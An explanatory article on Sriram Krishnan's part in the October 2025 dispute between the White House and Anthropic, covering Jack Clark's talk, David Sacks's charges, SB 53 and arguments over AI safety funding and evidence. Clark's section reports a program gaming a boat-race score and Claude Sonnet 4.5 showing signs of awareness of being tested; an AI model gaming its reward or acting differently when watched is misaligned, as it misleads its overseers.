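# Sriram Krishnan in the October 2025 dispute between the White House and Anthropic

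## Jack Clark's essay, David Sacks's accusation and the reaction to it

Sriram Krishnan was the senior White House policy adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) from January 2025 until June 2026. In October 2025 he joined a public dispute between his colleague David Sacks and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot. Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to get regulation that suited it. People who work on AI risks objected loudly, and Krishnan responded with a long post on X that was more about them than about Anthropic.

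Krishnan was born in Chennai and moved to the United States in 2007 to work at Microsoft, where he was a program manager on the Azure cloud service before its launch. He then built an advertising network at Facebook, worked at Snap, and ran core product work at Twitter. He became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021, opened its London office in 2023, and left for the White House at the end of 2024. There he co-wrote the July 2025 AI Action Plan with Sacks and Michael Kratsios. The plan aimed to remove rules that hindered AI development at home and to spread American models abroad. Krishnan called AI an "existential race with China", said market share would show who had won, and warned that separate rules in each state could slow American companies down.

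Sacks was a venture capitalist and podcaster who had become what 404 Media called the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar". According to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025), he too thought state laws would create a "patchwork" that stifled innovation and helped China. Jack Clark, on the other side of the dispute, was a former technology journalist who had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, where he was head of policy.

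The White House and Anthropic were already in dispute. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law requiring large AI developers to disclose safety practices and report serious incidents. Party politics also contributed, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly backed Kamala Harris for president. Sacks's attack intensified a frustration that had been building for months, according to Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025).

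### Clark's talk at The Curve

Clark gave his talk, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, and published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 431*, on 13 October 2025 (Clark, 2025). He began with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the creatures are still there when the light comes on. He told the audience they were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and accused some people of spending huge sums to persuade the public of the opposite.

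Clark was a technology optimist by his own definition, meaning he expected that people could build human-level general AI and that it might come soon. For a decade he had watched new abilities appear as developers used more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He thought of the systems as grown more than made, because developers set the starting conditions and get something nobody could have designed by hand.

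As evidence for the "creature", Clark cited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness. Clark said the tool sometimes seemed to act as though it were aware of being a tool, and compared this to a hammer coming off a factory line and saying that it is a hammer. In a preamble to the published text, he said his argument did not depend on whether such a system is really self-aware or only imitating a person. He was frightened because something complicated was going on inside it that its makers could neither fully explain nor predict.

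Clark said he was "deeply afraid" for two reasons. The first was that AI systems pursue goals that differ from what their makers intended. He recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment, which he had written up with Amodei, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing video game. The program never finished the race, because it could score more by driving in circles through a high-scoring barrel, repeatedly hitting walls and catching fire. He argued that a language model trained towards a measure that merely correlates with being helpful has the same problem. The second reason was that AI tools had begun to write useful pieces of the code for their own successors. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he could not rule out that a later system would want a say in its own design.

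The policy part of the talk was short and named no bill. Clark wanted AI companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to them, including labour groups and religious leaders. He urged the public to force companies to release information about whatever worried it: economic data for people anxious about jobs, monitoring data for people anxious about mental health and children's safety, and details of misaligned systems, whose goals depart from their makers' intentions. He expected a crisis at some point and wanted a transparency regime in place before it. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could take that remark as a plan to use a crisis, while a friendly reader takes it as a warning against rushed laws.

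### Sacks's two charges

On 14 October, Sacks quoted Clark's post on X and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

These two claims need different evidence. The first is about Anthropic's aims and methods, while the second is about cause and effect in state legislatures and could be false even if the first were true.

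The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that states introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and that 145 became law. It is hard to see how one company could be principally responsible for that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #138 Part 2*, could remember only one state bill that Anthropic had ever endorsed outright, SB 53, and said that Sacks himself had praised it a week earlier as a possible national model. Anthropic had asked for California's earlier and stricter SB 1047 to be weakened, and then withheld its endorsement. Mowshowitz wrote as an open opponent of Sacks, but Sacks's post contains no answer to his point. It is easier to defend the narrower charge that Anthropic, by opposing the moratorium, helped to keep the states free to legislate, whatever it thought of the bills they went on to write.

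### Regulatory capture, sincerity and advantage

Regulatory capture means that a firm or industry bends public rules to its own advantage, for example by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Neither definition requires anyone to lie. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can happen without a plot. Industry groups have more money than the general public and more reason to care about any given rule, so the rules gradually shift in their favor. This shift is stronger where technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

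Sacks's first charge therefore raises the questions of whether Anthropic believes its own warnings and whether the rules it supports would favour it. Both could be true, since a firm can be wholly sincere and still profit from a rule.

The regulatory economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two sets of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more illegal liquor when the legal shops were shut. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of what it terms AI "technopanics", has applied the story to AI and cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In this account of regulatory capture, the people raising the alarm are sincere, but others profit from the rules they support. Anthropic is an awkward case because it could both believe its own warnings and profit from regulation.

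Whether Anthropic does profit from regulation depends on the rule. A company that already publishes its safety tests will find a law requiring publication easier to obey than a rival that publishes nothing will. But Sacks named startups as the victims, and SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue under $500 million, as Amodei (2025) pointed out a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Any direct advantage from that law would therefore be over other large developers. Exemptions can cover fewer firms over time, however. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that if a law applies to models above a fixed technical threshold, ordinary progress will eventually bring smaller firms under it, including some that might be unable to comply. A revenue threshold is less exposed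 to this problem, because a firm's revenue has to grow before the law applies to it.

Regulatory capture can also lead to fewer rules. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly that industry influence would leave AI with weak regulation or none. Agenda-setting, meaning industry influence over which questions policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. On this view, a White House team drawn from technology investment is open to the same suspicion as Anthropic. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical for this reason, and whether Anthropic was hypocritical for professing fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

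### The first reactions

Most of those who answered Sacks addressed whether Clark was sincere. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark was "simply being sincere". Roon, the pseudonym of an employee at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic was obviously sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that the essay would sound so deranged to ordinary people that nobody would publish it without believing it. He also found it comic that an administration that had filled its AI posts with venture capitalists' associates and technology executives was complaining about regulatory capture.

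Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good one, because lobbyists who want a rule usually try to sound moderate, and Clark's speech about creatures in the dark did not. But the argument is about Clark's state of mind and doesn't settle whether Anthropic stands to gain.

Albergotti (2025), a reporter with long experience of corporate spin, also judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks looked at steady improvement in a competitive market and concluded that the frightening predictions had failed, while Clark thought it was too early to say so because AI might yet learn to improve itself. Albergotti also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who criticised Anthropic from the opposite side to Sacks. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were truly worried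 but held this against the company, arguing that by building AI while warning about it, Anthropic made it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. He also thought that Anthropic benefited from presenting safety as a problem to work on.

Mowshowitz rejected both of Sacks's charges. He called the first laughable because a company trying to capture regulators would be unlikely to antagonize the White House's own AI czar. That argument is weaker than he suggested, since a firm without influence in Washington might well seek it in Sacramento, which is roughly what Sacks alleged. Mowshowitz also said that Sacks must have known his statement was untrue, but he had no better support for that claim than Sacks had for his own.

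Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, defended Anthropic. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Keith Rabois supported Sacks. Andreessen co-founded the firm where Krishnan had been a partner.

Clark responded mildly, telling Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. In a thread on X, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he addressed Sacks directly and wrote almost entirely about startups. He said that Anthropic served more than 300,000 business customers and had learned from working with young companies that simple rules would help them, if a threshold exempted the smallest ones. He preferred a federal transparency rule, which he compared to the labels on food and medicine, and described SB 53 as a light measure that would produce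 evidence for such a rule. He also argued that acting early would make a harsh, reactive crackdown, like the one he thought had hurt the nuclear industry, less likely. He closed by offering to work with Sacks and his team.

The thread answered the complaint about startups but not the one about fear. The nuclear comparison does connect the two, because it puts in commercial terms what Clark had told the audience at The Curve, that a modest rule now is better than whatever follows a crisis. That view could come from sincere belief or from a company's self-interest.

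### The exchange from 13 to 21 October 2025

- **13 October.** Clark published the text of his talk.
- **14 October.** Sacks quoted Clark's post and made his two charges. Clark's thread and the replies about his sincerity followed over the next few days.
- **Later that week.** Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and added his own long comment on the AI safety movement.
- **16 October.** Axios described the affair as a war of words between the White House and Anthropic.
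- **By 21 October.** Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, an investor in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied by accusing Hoffman of funding "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Nolan, who reported these exchanges, added that Sacks denied singling Anthropic out for federal scrutiny and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.
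- **21 October.** Amodei published his statement on Anthropic's policy positions, in which, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) put it, the company again sought to work with the administration while arguing for a national standard.

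## Krishnan's claim that AI safety advocates are a political lobby

Krishnan's post opens "On AI safety lobbying" and says Sacks made his accusation "yesterday", so it must date from about 15 October. Krishnan described the people who were angry with Sacks as a political lobby that had lost power. He also questioned how AI safety organisations handle evidence. These are research and advocacy groups that work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

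Published accounts give the political half only in fragments. Nolan summarised it and quoted two phrases. Mowshowitz quoted the other half at length but declined to revisit old disagreements, and referred to three stories Krishnan had told about the past only as (a), (b) and (c). Neither his reply nor Ó hÉigeartaigh's gives Krishnan's wording, but Mowshowitz's suggests that one of the stories concerned the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggests that Krishnan also raised open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

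According to Nolan, Krishnan argued that the lobby for AI safety and effective altruism had traditionally allied with the left. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety work. Krishnan said its members were angry because they had lost influence and credibility. He wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to try to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He also warned that overregulation could stifle innovation and cede the field to China.

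### Whom Krishnan accused

Some reports counted Krishnan among Anthropic's critics. He was sharing a post by Sacks, who had attacked the company by name, but the passages from Krishnan that Nolan and Mowshowitz quoted are about safety organisations in general and do not mention Anthropic. Mowshowitz complained that the past events Krishnan cited had little to do with the company. Anthropic attended the Bletchley Park summit, as did every other leading AI developer, but it played no central part there.

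Sacks made a similar charge about California, but he aimed it at Anthropic. In a post that 404 Media quoted, he accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states. Krishnan's quoted words do not mention "woke" AI. Anthropic can respond to Sacks by opening its own record to inspection, but that record cannot show whether a wider movement of advocacy groups behaved as Krishnan said.

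### The alliance with the left and the anger at Sacks

Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had mocked Sacks's accusation, partly agreed with Krishnan. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, he said that AI safety groups had lobbied and had been influential, particularly on the Biden administration, and that some people might say too influential. He added that the AI "ethics" camp had complained about this too. That camp focuses on present harms such as discrimination, which are closer to the usual concerns of the left, so its complaint counts against the idea of a settled alliance.

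The evidence for the alliance is better in California. Safety advocates campaigned for SB 1047 in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, an account from the advocates' side, lists the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the director Adam McKay among their supporters. SB 53's two legislative sponsors were both Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

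But Gavin Newsom, a Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047. And Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for SB 53, built a coalition that Qureshi described as including "family-first conservatives" and grieving mothers along with actors and safety researchers. Mowshowitz pointed to polls that show almost no partisan split over AI regulation. He described people on his own side as libertarian techno-optimists who agree with the technology right about energy, construction and the spread of AI. So Krishnan was roughly right about where the movement had won its laws, though that is partly because Democrats run California. His claim is weaker if he meant that the movement's aims are left-wing.

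Krishnan's explanation of the anger is harder to test because it concerns motives. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected it, saying that safety advocates fear AI developers are heading for a catastrophe that could kill or disempower humanity, and that Krishnan misread this as a fear of losing political power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mowshowitz both gave a simpler explanation, that people reacted to Sacks as they did because he had accused Clark of deliberate scaremongering and those who knew Clark thought this was false.

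The timing favours them, because Trump had been in office for almost nine months by 14 October and safety advocates had been losing ground in Washington for even longer. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 press report published when Biden was still president, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta that had already persuaded important lawmakers to soften their warnings about AI. Sacks's post was the new event in mid-October. Krishnan could still answer that people who have lost influence take offence more easily, and nothing in the replies rules that out.

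### The "AI safety industrial complex"

The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the arms makers and armed forces that shared an interest in military spending. Applied to AI safety, it implies a network of organisations that depend on public fear of AI for their money and standing.

Sacks had been using similar language. Mowshowitz, in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, complained that Sacks talked about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" all the time. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its funding at $1 billion. ("Doomer" is a disparaging word for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Krishnan's quoted words include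 no sum.

Critics of the movement can point to real links between its funding and its political influence. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an article in From the New World, says that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA. According to the article, the Center then set up a separate lobbying arm, co-sponsored SB 1047 and drafted the bill "in all but name". The article is hostile, but it also quotes the group's own policy counsel, who said the group set up the lobbying arm in response to enquiries from policymakers, including the bill's author, Scott Wiener.

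Later writers disagree about the size of the network. Leicht, in *The Flood*, counted only "a handful of advocacy organisations" working on AI safety policy in Washington and complained that one narrow style of tactics dominated them. He expected much more money to arrive as employees of AI companies grew rich. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, granted that many well-funded groups were trying to warn the public about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he argued that industry insiders were promoting the story of a bought campaign for their own reasons. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million in 2026 to Public First, a political fund that supports AI safety.

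Opponents of AI regulation have more money than the safety advocates. According to Qureshi, the anti-regulation lobbyists whom Encode faced had $125 million in funding. The 2024 campaign against regulation in Washington included the chip maker Nvidia, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan then worked. In California, two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to disclosure filings that Mowshowitz cited. He thought these sums were tiny compared with what was at stake.

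"Lobby" is therefore a fair word for the safety groups, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not dispute it. "Industrial complex" is much harder to defend, because it suggests that the worry exists because someone pays for it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation, and 72 per cent of respondents said that research on AI safety should have a higher priority. Advocacy may have swayed some of them, but few can have been paid by the safety groups.

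### National law through California

Krishnan accused safety groups of wanting a California law to govern the whole country and of pursuing that goal by stealth. SB 53 is the obvious test of these accusations, because Newsom had signed it on 29 September, about two weeks before the post.

The law applies to developers of the most powerful models, which take extraordinary amounts of computing power to train, and its main duties fall on companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must publish a framework explaining how they govern and reduce risks, disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report violations and includes plans for a public computing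 cluster for research. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The origins of SB 53 were publicly documented. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and industry experts, which published its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the organisations behind it near the top: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8.

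The accusation about national reach is much closer to the truth, and the law's supporters said as much. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", especially while no comprehensive federal framework existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that state legislators hoped such laws might become "de facto national standards". New York's legislature had already approved a similar bill, for which Encode also campaigned. Because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, the safety practices they must publish there also inform people elsewhere.

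Krishnan's side has a constitutional argument for objecting to this. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that if states could legislate without limit on goods sold across their borders, a large state such as California could decide what kinds of products the whole country gets. Courts have read the Constitution as restricting such state laws even where Congress has passed no law. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told the House Judiciary Committee that matters affecting national economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, so states may not act on them even when Congress has not. This is a serious objection to a state law that dictates how models must behave. It has less force against SB 53, which requires developers to disclose and report but lets them decide what to build.

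The objection about cost is also weak against SB 53. Thierer warned in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that "Little Tech" would not survive the paperwork that Democratic states were creating, and noted that even a simple change to a privacy policy can cost a startup $6,000 in legal fees. He was objecting to a wider set of state rules on algorithms, including audits. Wiener's California State Senate office said that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the result and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking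 with Tech Opposition*.

Anthropic also acted in public, endorsing the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In December it became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

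Anthropic prefers federal AI rules, but it opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because the measure would have preempted, or overridden, those laws without putting a federal rule in their place. State attorneys general from both parties also opposed the moratorium in May 2025 (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*), and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The margin may exaggerate senators' agreement, since they often join the winning side once a result is clear. Even so, nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium, so it cannot have failed only because the safety lobby had allies on the left.

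Leicht argued during the October dispute that the technology right and people worried about AI should still strike a bargain over preemption. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but doubted that the administration would offer substantial federal rules in exchange, enforce them, or stop attacking the people it had made the deal with.

### Overregulation and China

Krishnan's warning about China also had a precedent in the industry campaign of 2024, which argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China. The warning applies to SB 53 only if the law would slow American developers down, and most of the large ones were already publishing the kind of safety reports it requires. The argument is stronger against dozens of conflicting state laws, which Krishnan had worried about for longer.

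Amodei answered that one state law confined to the largest companies was a small danger compared with selling American chips to Chinese data centres. He said that Anthropic was the only leading developer to restrict sales of its AI services to companies under Chinese control, and that doing so cost it significant revenue. This challenged the administration's own chip policy, but it only partly answers Krishnan, because chip sales and bad regulation could both help China. Mowshowitz thought future AI systems were more likely than China to win the race, an argument that will persuade only readers who already share his view of where AI is heading.

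### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei's remarks on China come from the statement he published on 21 October, the company's fullest answer to the White House. He wrote of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies without naming Sacks or Krishnan. Much of the statement lists ways in which the company was already working with the administration:

- The Department of War had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million in July to develop prototypes for national security.
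- Federal agencies could get Claude for $1, and it was running on classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir.
- Anthropic had publicly praised Krishnan and Sacks's AI Action Plan and supported Trump's efforts to expand energy supply.
- It had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and former senior Trump officials sat on its advisory council.

On state law, Amodei said Anthropic had opposed only one proposed amendment to Trump's budget bill, the moratorium, because it would have blocked state action without a federal alternative. He had proposed a national standard months earlier and said he was ready to work with both parties on one. Anthropic had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly, and had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies.

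He also denied any wish to hurt startups. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and tens of thousands of startups were among its customers, so he said damaging them "makes no sense for us". That reasoning is persuasive about startups that build products on Claude, but less so about startups that might want to train a rival to it.

404 Media read the statement as an attempt to calm investors and mocked its deference to Trump, but found more substance in the passages on SB 53 and on political bias in AI models. In the passage on bias, Amodei answered Sacks's complaint about "woke" AI by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less biased than most of its competitors.

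The statement counters Krishnan best on California and China, where Amodei could explain what Anthropic had supported and why. Its list of hires and government contracts also makes it hard to portray Anthropic itself as an arm of the left. But Amodei wrote nothing about effective altruism or the safety organisations, including whether they had allied with Democrats, or about why so many people were angry with Sacks.

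## Krishnan's claim that AI safety organisations filter their evidence

In his statement, Amodei also did not address the part of Krishnan's post that its critics took most seriously. Krishnan acknowledged that safety organisations employ smart people, including friends of his, who do good technical work. But he complained that the organisations lack humility about their own biases and hire too many people who think alike, and said this "taints" the work.

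Krishnan's argument is roughly that staff at AI safety organisations share one outlook and depend on one set of funders, and that people with a shared outlook tend to look for and publish evidence that fits it. He therefore considers their policy advice hard to trust, because there is "an ideology you are being sold behind it".

Krishnan made most of this case through questions, which Mowshowitz quoted and answered one by one. Krishnan asked how many employees have a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, below 10 per cent. He asked why organisations such as Open Philanthropy fund most of the people who forecast when AI will reach given levels of ability, and why so few of these forecasters come from wider engineering circles or other walks of life. He also asked how often safety organisations talk to people who use or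 sell AI, or to critics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The questions are fair, but Krishnan offered no figures to answer them.

### How much a filtered report is worth

Suppose, for example, that a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI risk is real, and a research group then publishes an alarming report. If the group is three times as likely to publish such a report when the risk is real as when it is not, the reader's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent.

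Now suppose the group would sound the alarm almost regardless, with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it is not. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81,

or about 11 per cent. Nobody in the group has lied, and the report may even be right, but the reader has learned very little from its conclusion.

The same calculation applies to officials and investors who lean the other way, as the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected. Suppose an investor has a 90 per cent chance of calling AI safe if it is safe, and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. A reader who put the chance that AI is unsafe at 10 per cent should then lower it only to about 9 per cent after hearing the investor call it safe. Krishnan came to the White House from a venture capital firm, so readers have similar reason to discount his own reassurances.

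A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's leaning. If the reader's estimate starts at 10 per cent, a reassuring report from the alarm-prone group would lower it to about 5, and an alarmed statement from the investor would raise it to about 18.

All this assumes the reader knows only the conclusion. A reader who can inspect the data or repeat the test depends much less on the leanings of whoever ran it. Mowshowitz made the related point that a lack of varied viewpoints affects which technical questions a group chooses more than how well it answers them. He considered safety groups' handling of evidence imperfect but far better than the norm. That opinion needs discounting too, because he is on their side, but he accepted Krishnan's challenge as valid for timeline forecasts and advocacy, where outsiders can check much less.

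### The 10 per cent threshold

Mowshowitz objected that 10 per cent was exceptionally low. He would have asked how many employees were below 50 per cent, and he agreed that an organisation where everyone was above 90 per cent needed a plan for hearing other views. He also wondered why anyone below 10 per cent would want to work there. People can work to prevent a disaster they think unlikely, as engineers can with reactor meltdowns.

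Estimates below 10 per cent were also common among AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), those asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. At least half of them were therefore below Krishnan's threshold, while a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that between 38 and 51 per cent of the survey's respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

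In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited, also by AI Impacts, the figure was higher, with over half of respondents putting the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Even so, a safety organisation whose employees' estimates matched those of the field would have many employees below 10 per cent. Neither Krishnan nor Mowshowitz gave a count for any real organisation, and probably few come close to matching the field.

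But the surveys weaken Krishnan's conclusion. A large share of the researchers surveyed saw a substantial risk, even though safety organisations had not hired them. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning publicly about AI in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

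A sceptic might object that AI Impacts is close to the safety movement, or that worried researchers are more likely to answer its surveys. Katja Grace, who led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods because she thought misunderstandings had made the surveys seem less robust than they were.

Self-selection can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard, which used a question adapted from the 2023 one. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent before the event began. The paper attributes the gap from the 2023 result partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI. If worried people are more likely to attend such an event, they are probably also more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

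Familiarity with AI safety may also explain the gap between safety staff and other researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Safety advocates can take this to mean that outsiders are less worried because they know less about the subject. Krishnan could answer that people who find the ideas unconvincing don't go on to study them.

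### Who pays for forecasts and who makes them

Mowshowitz thought Krishnan had confused the people who make timeline forecasts with the people who pay for them. He said organisations like Open Philanthropy fund the forecasts because nobody else will. He wanted the federal government to have a forecasting department, and complained that it had instead cut the Office of Net Assessment, the Defense Department unit he thought came closest to one.

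Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason to fund the research. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team, which Carlsmith joined in 2019 and later led, that investigated the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses about AI was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A funder ought to examine a belief before spending heavily on it. Once the money is committed, though, the funder has a reason to hope the belief was right, and Krishnan's suspicion is reasonable to that extent. Carlsmith's move from the main funder of AI safety to a company that builds AI also shows how closely connected the people in this field are.

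The funders' financial interests do not all favour alarm. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that two leading donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, had much of their wealth invested in AI, and listed employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation as other funders. Such donors would lose money if the warnings they fund led to a halt in AI development. This makes it less likely that they fund those warnings out of self-interest, but it does not broaden the range of funders.

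Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded Krishnan's point about who makes the forecasts, saying it was probably true that forecasting efforts had not always drawn on diverse enough expertise. He also thought that parts of the AI safety movement had at times relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high p(doom) estimates.

Mowshowitz was less willing to concede, and asked whether physicists should also invite people from other walks of life to build their models. He pointed out that organisers had already consulted outsiders, in panels of "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. He considered the superforecasters' long timelines and low risk estimates nonsense, and partly blamed poor incentives. But he accepted that their views were evidence against his own. He would have become more confident of the danger if they had put p(doom) at 50 per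 cent, so to be consistent he had to become a little less confident when they did not.

A year later, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared some of the forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. The public and AI experts had also underestimated it, though the experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, so he belongs to the circle Krishnan distrusted. But readers can check the forecasts he scored, and he acknowledged that he had underestimated progress too.

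Wider recruitment would therefore have made forecasts of AI's speed worse, at least over that period. Its effect on estimates of risk is harder to judge, because nobody can score a p(doom) in the same way. The company heads came closest even though they had a commercial reason to promise fast progress, so a prediction still needs to be checked when the forecaster's bias is known.

### Talking to critics and users

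Mowshowitz answered Krishnan well on two of the three critics he had named. Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI systems can do AI research and development. Kapoor had attended The Curve, where Clark gave his talk, and hosted a panel on the next year of AI progress with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh had cited Narayanan and Kapoor in his last two papers. The grant is good evidence against Krishnan's claim because safety advocates' main funder paid a prominent sceptic to help measure one of the developments they fear most, AI that speeds up AI research. It is weaker evidence of how often the staff of safety organisations hear from people who disagree with them.

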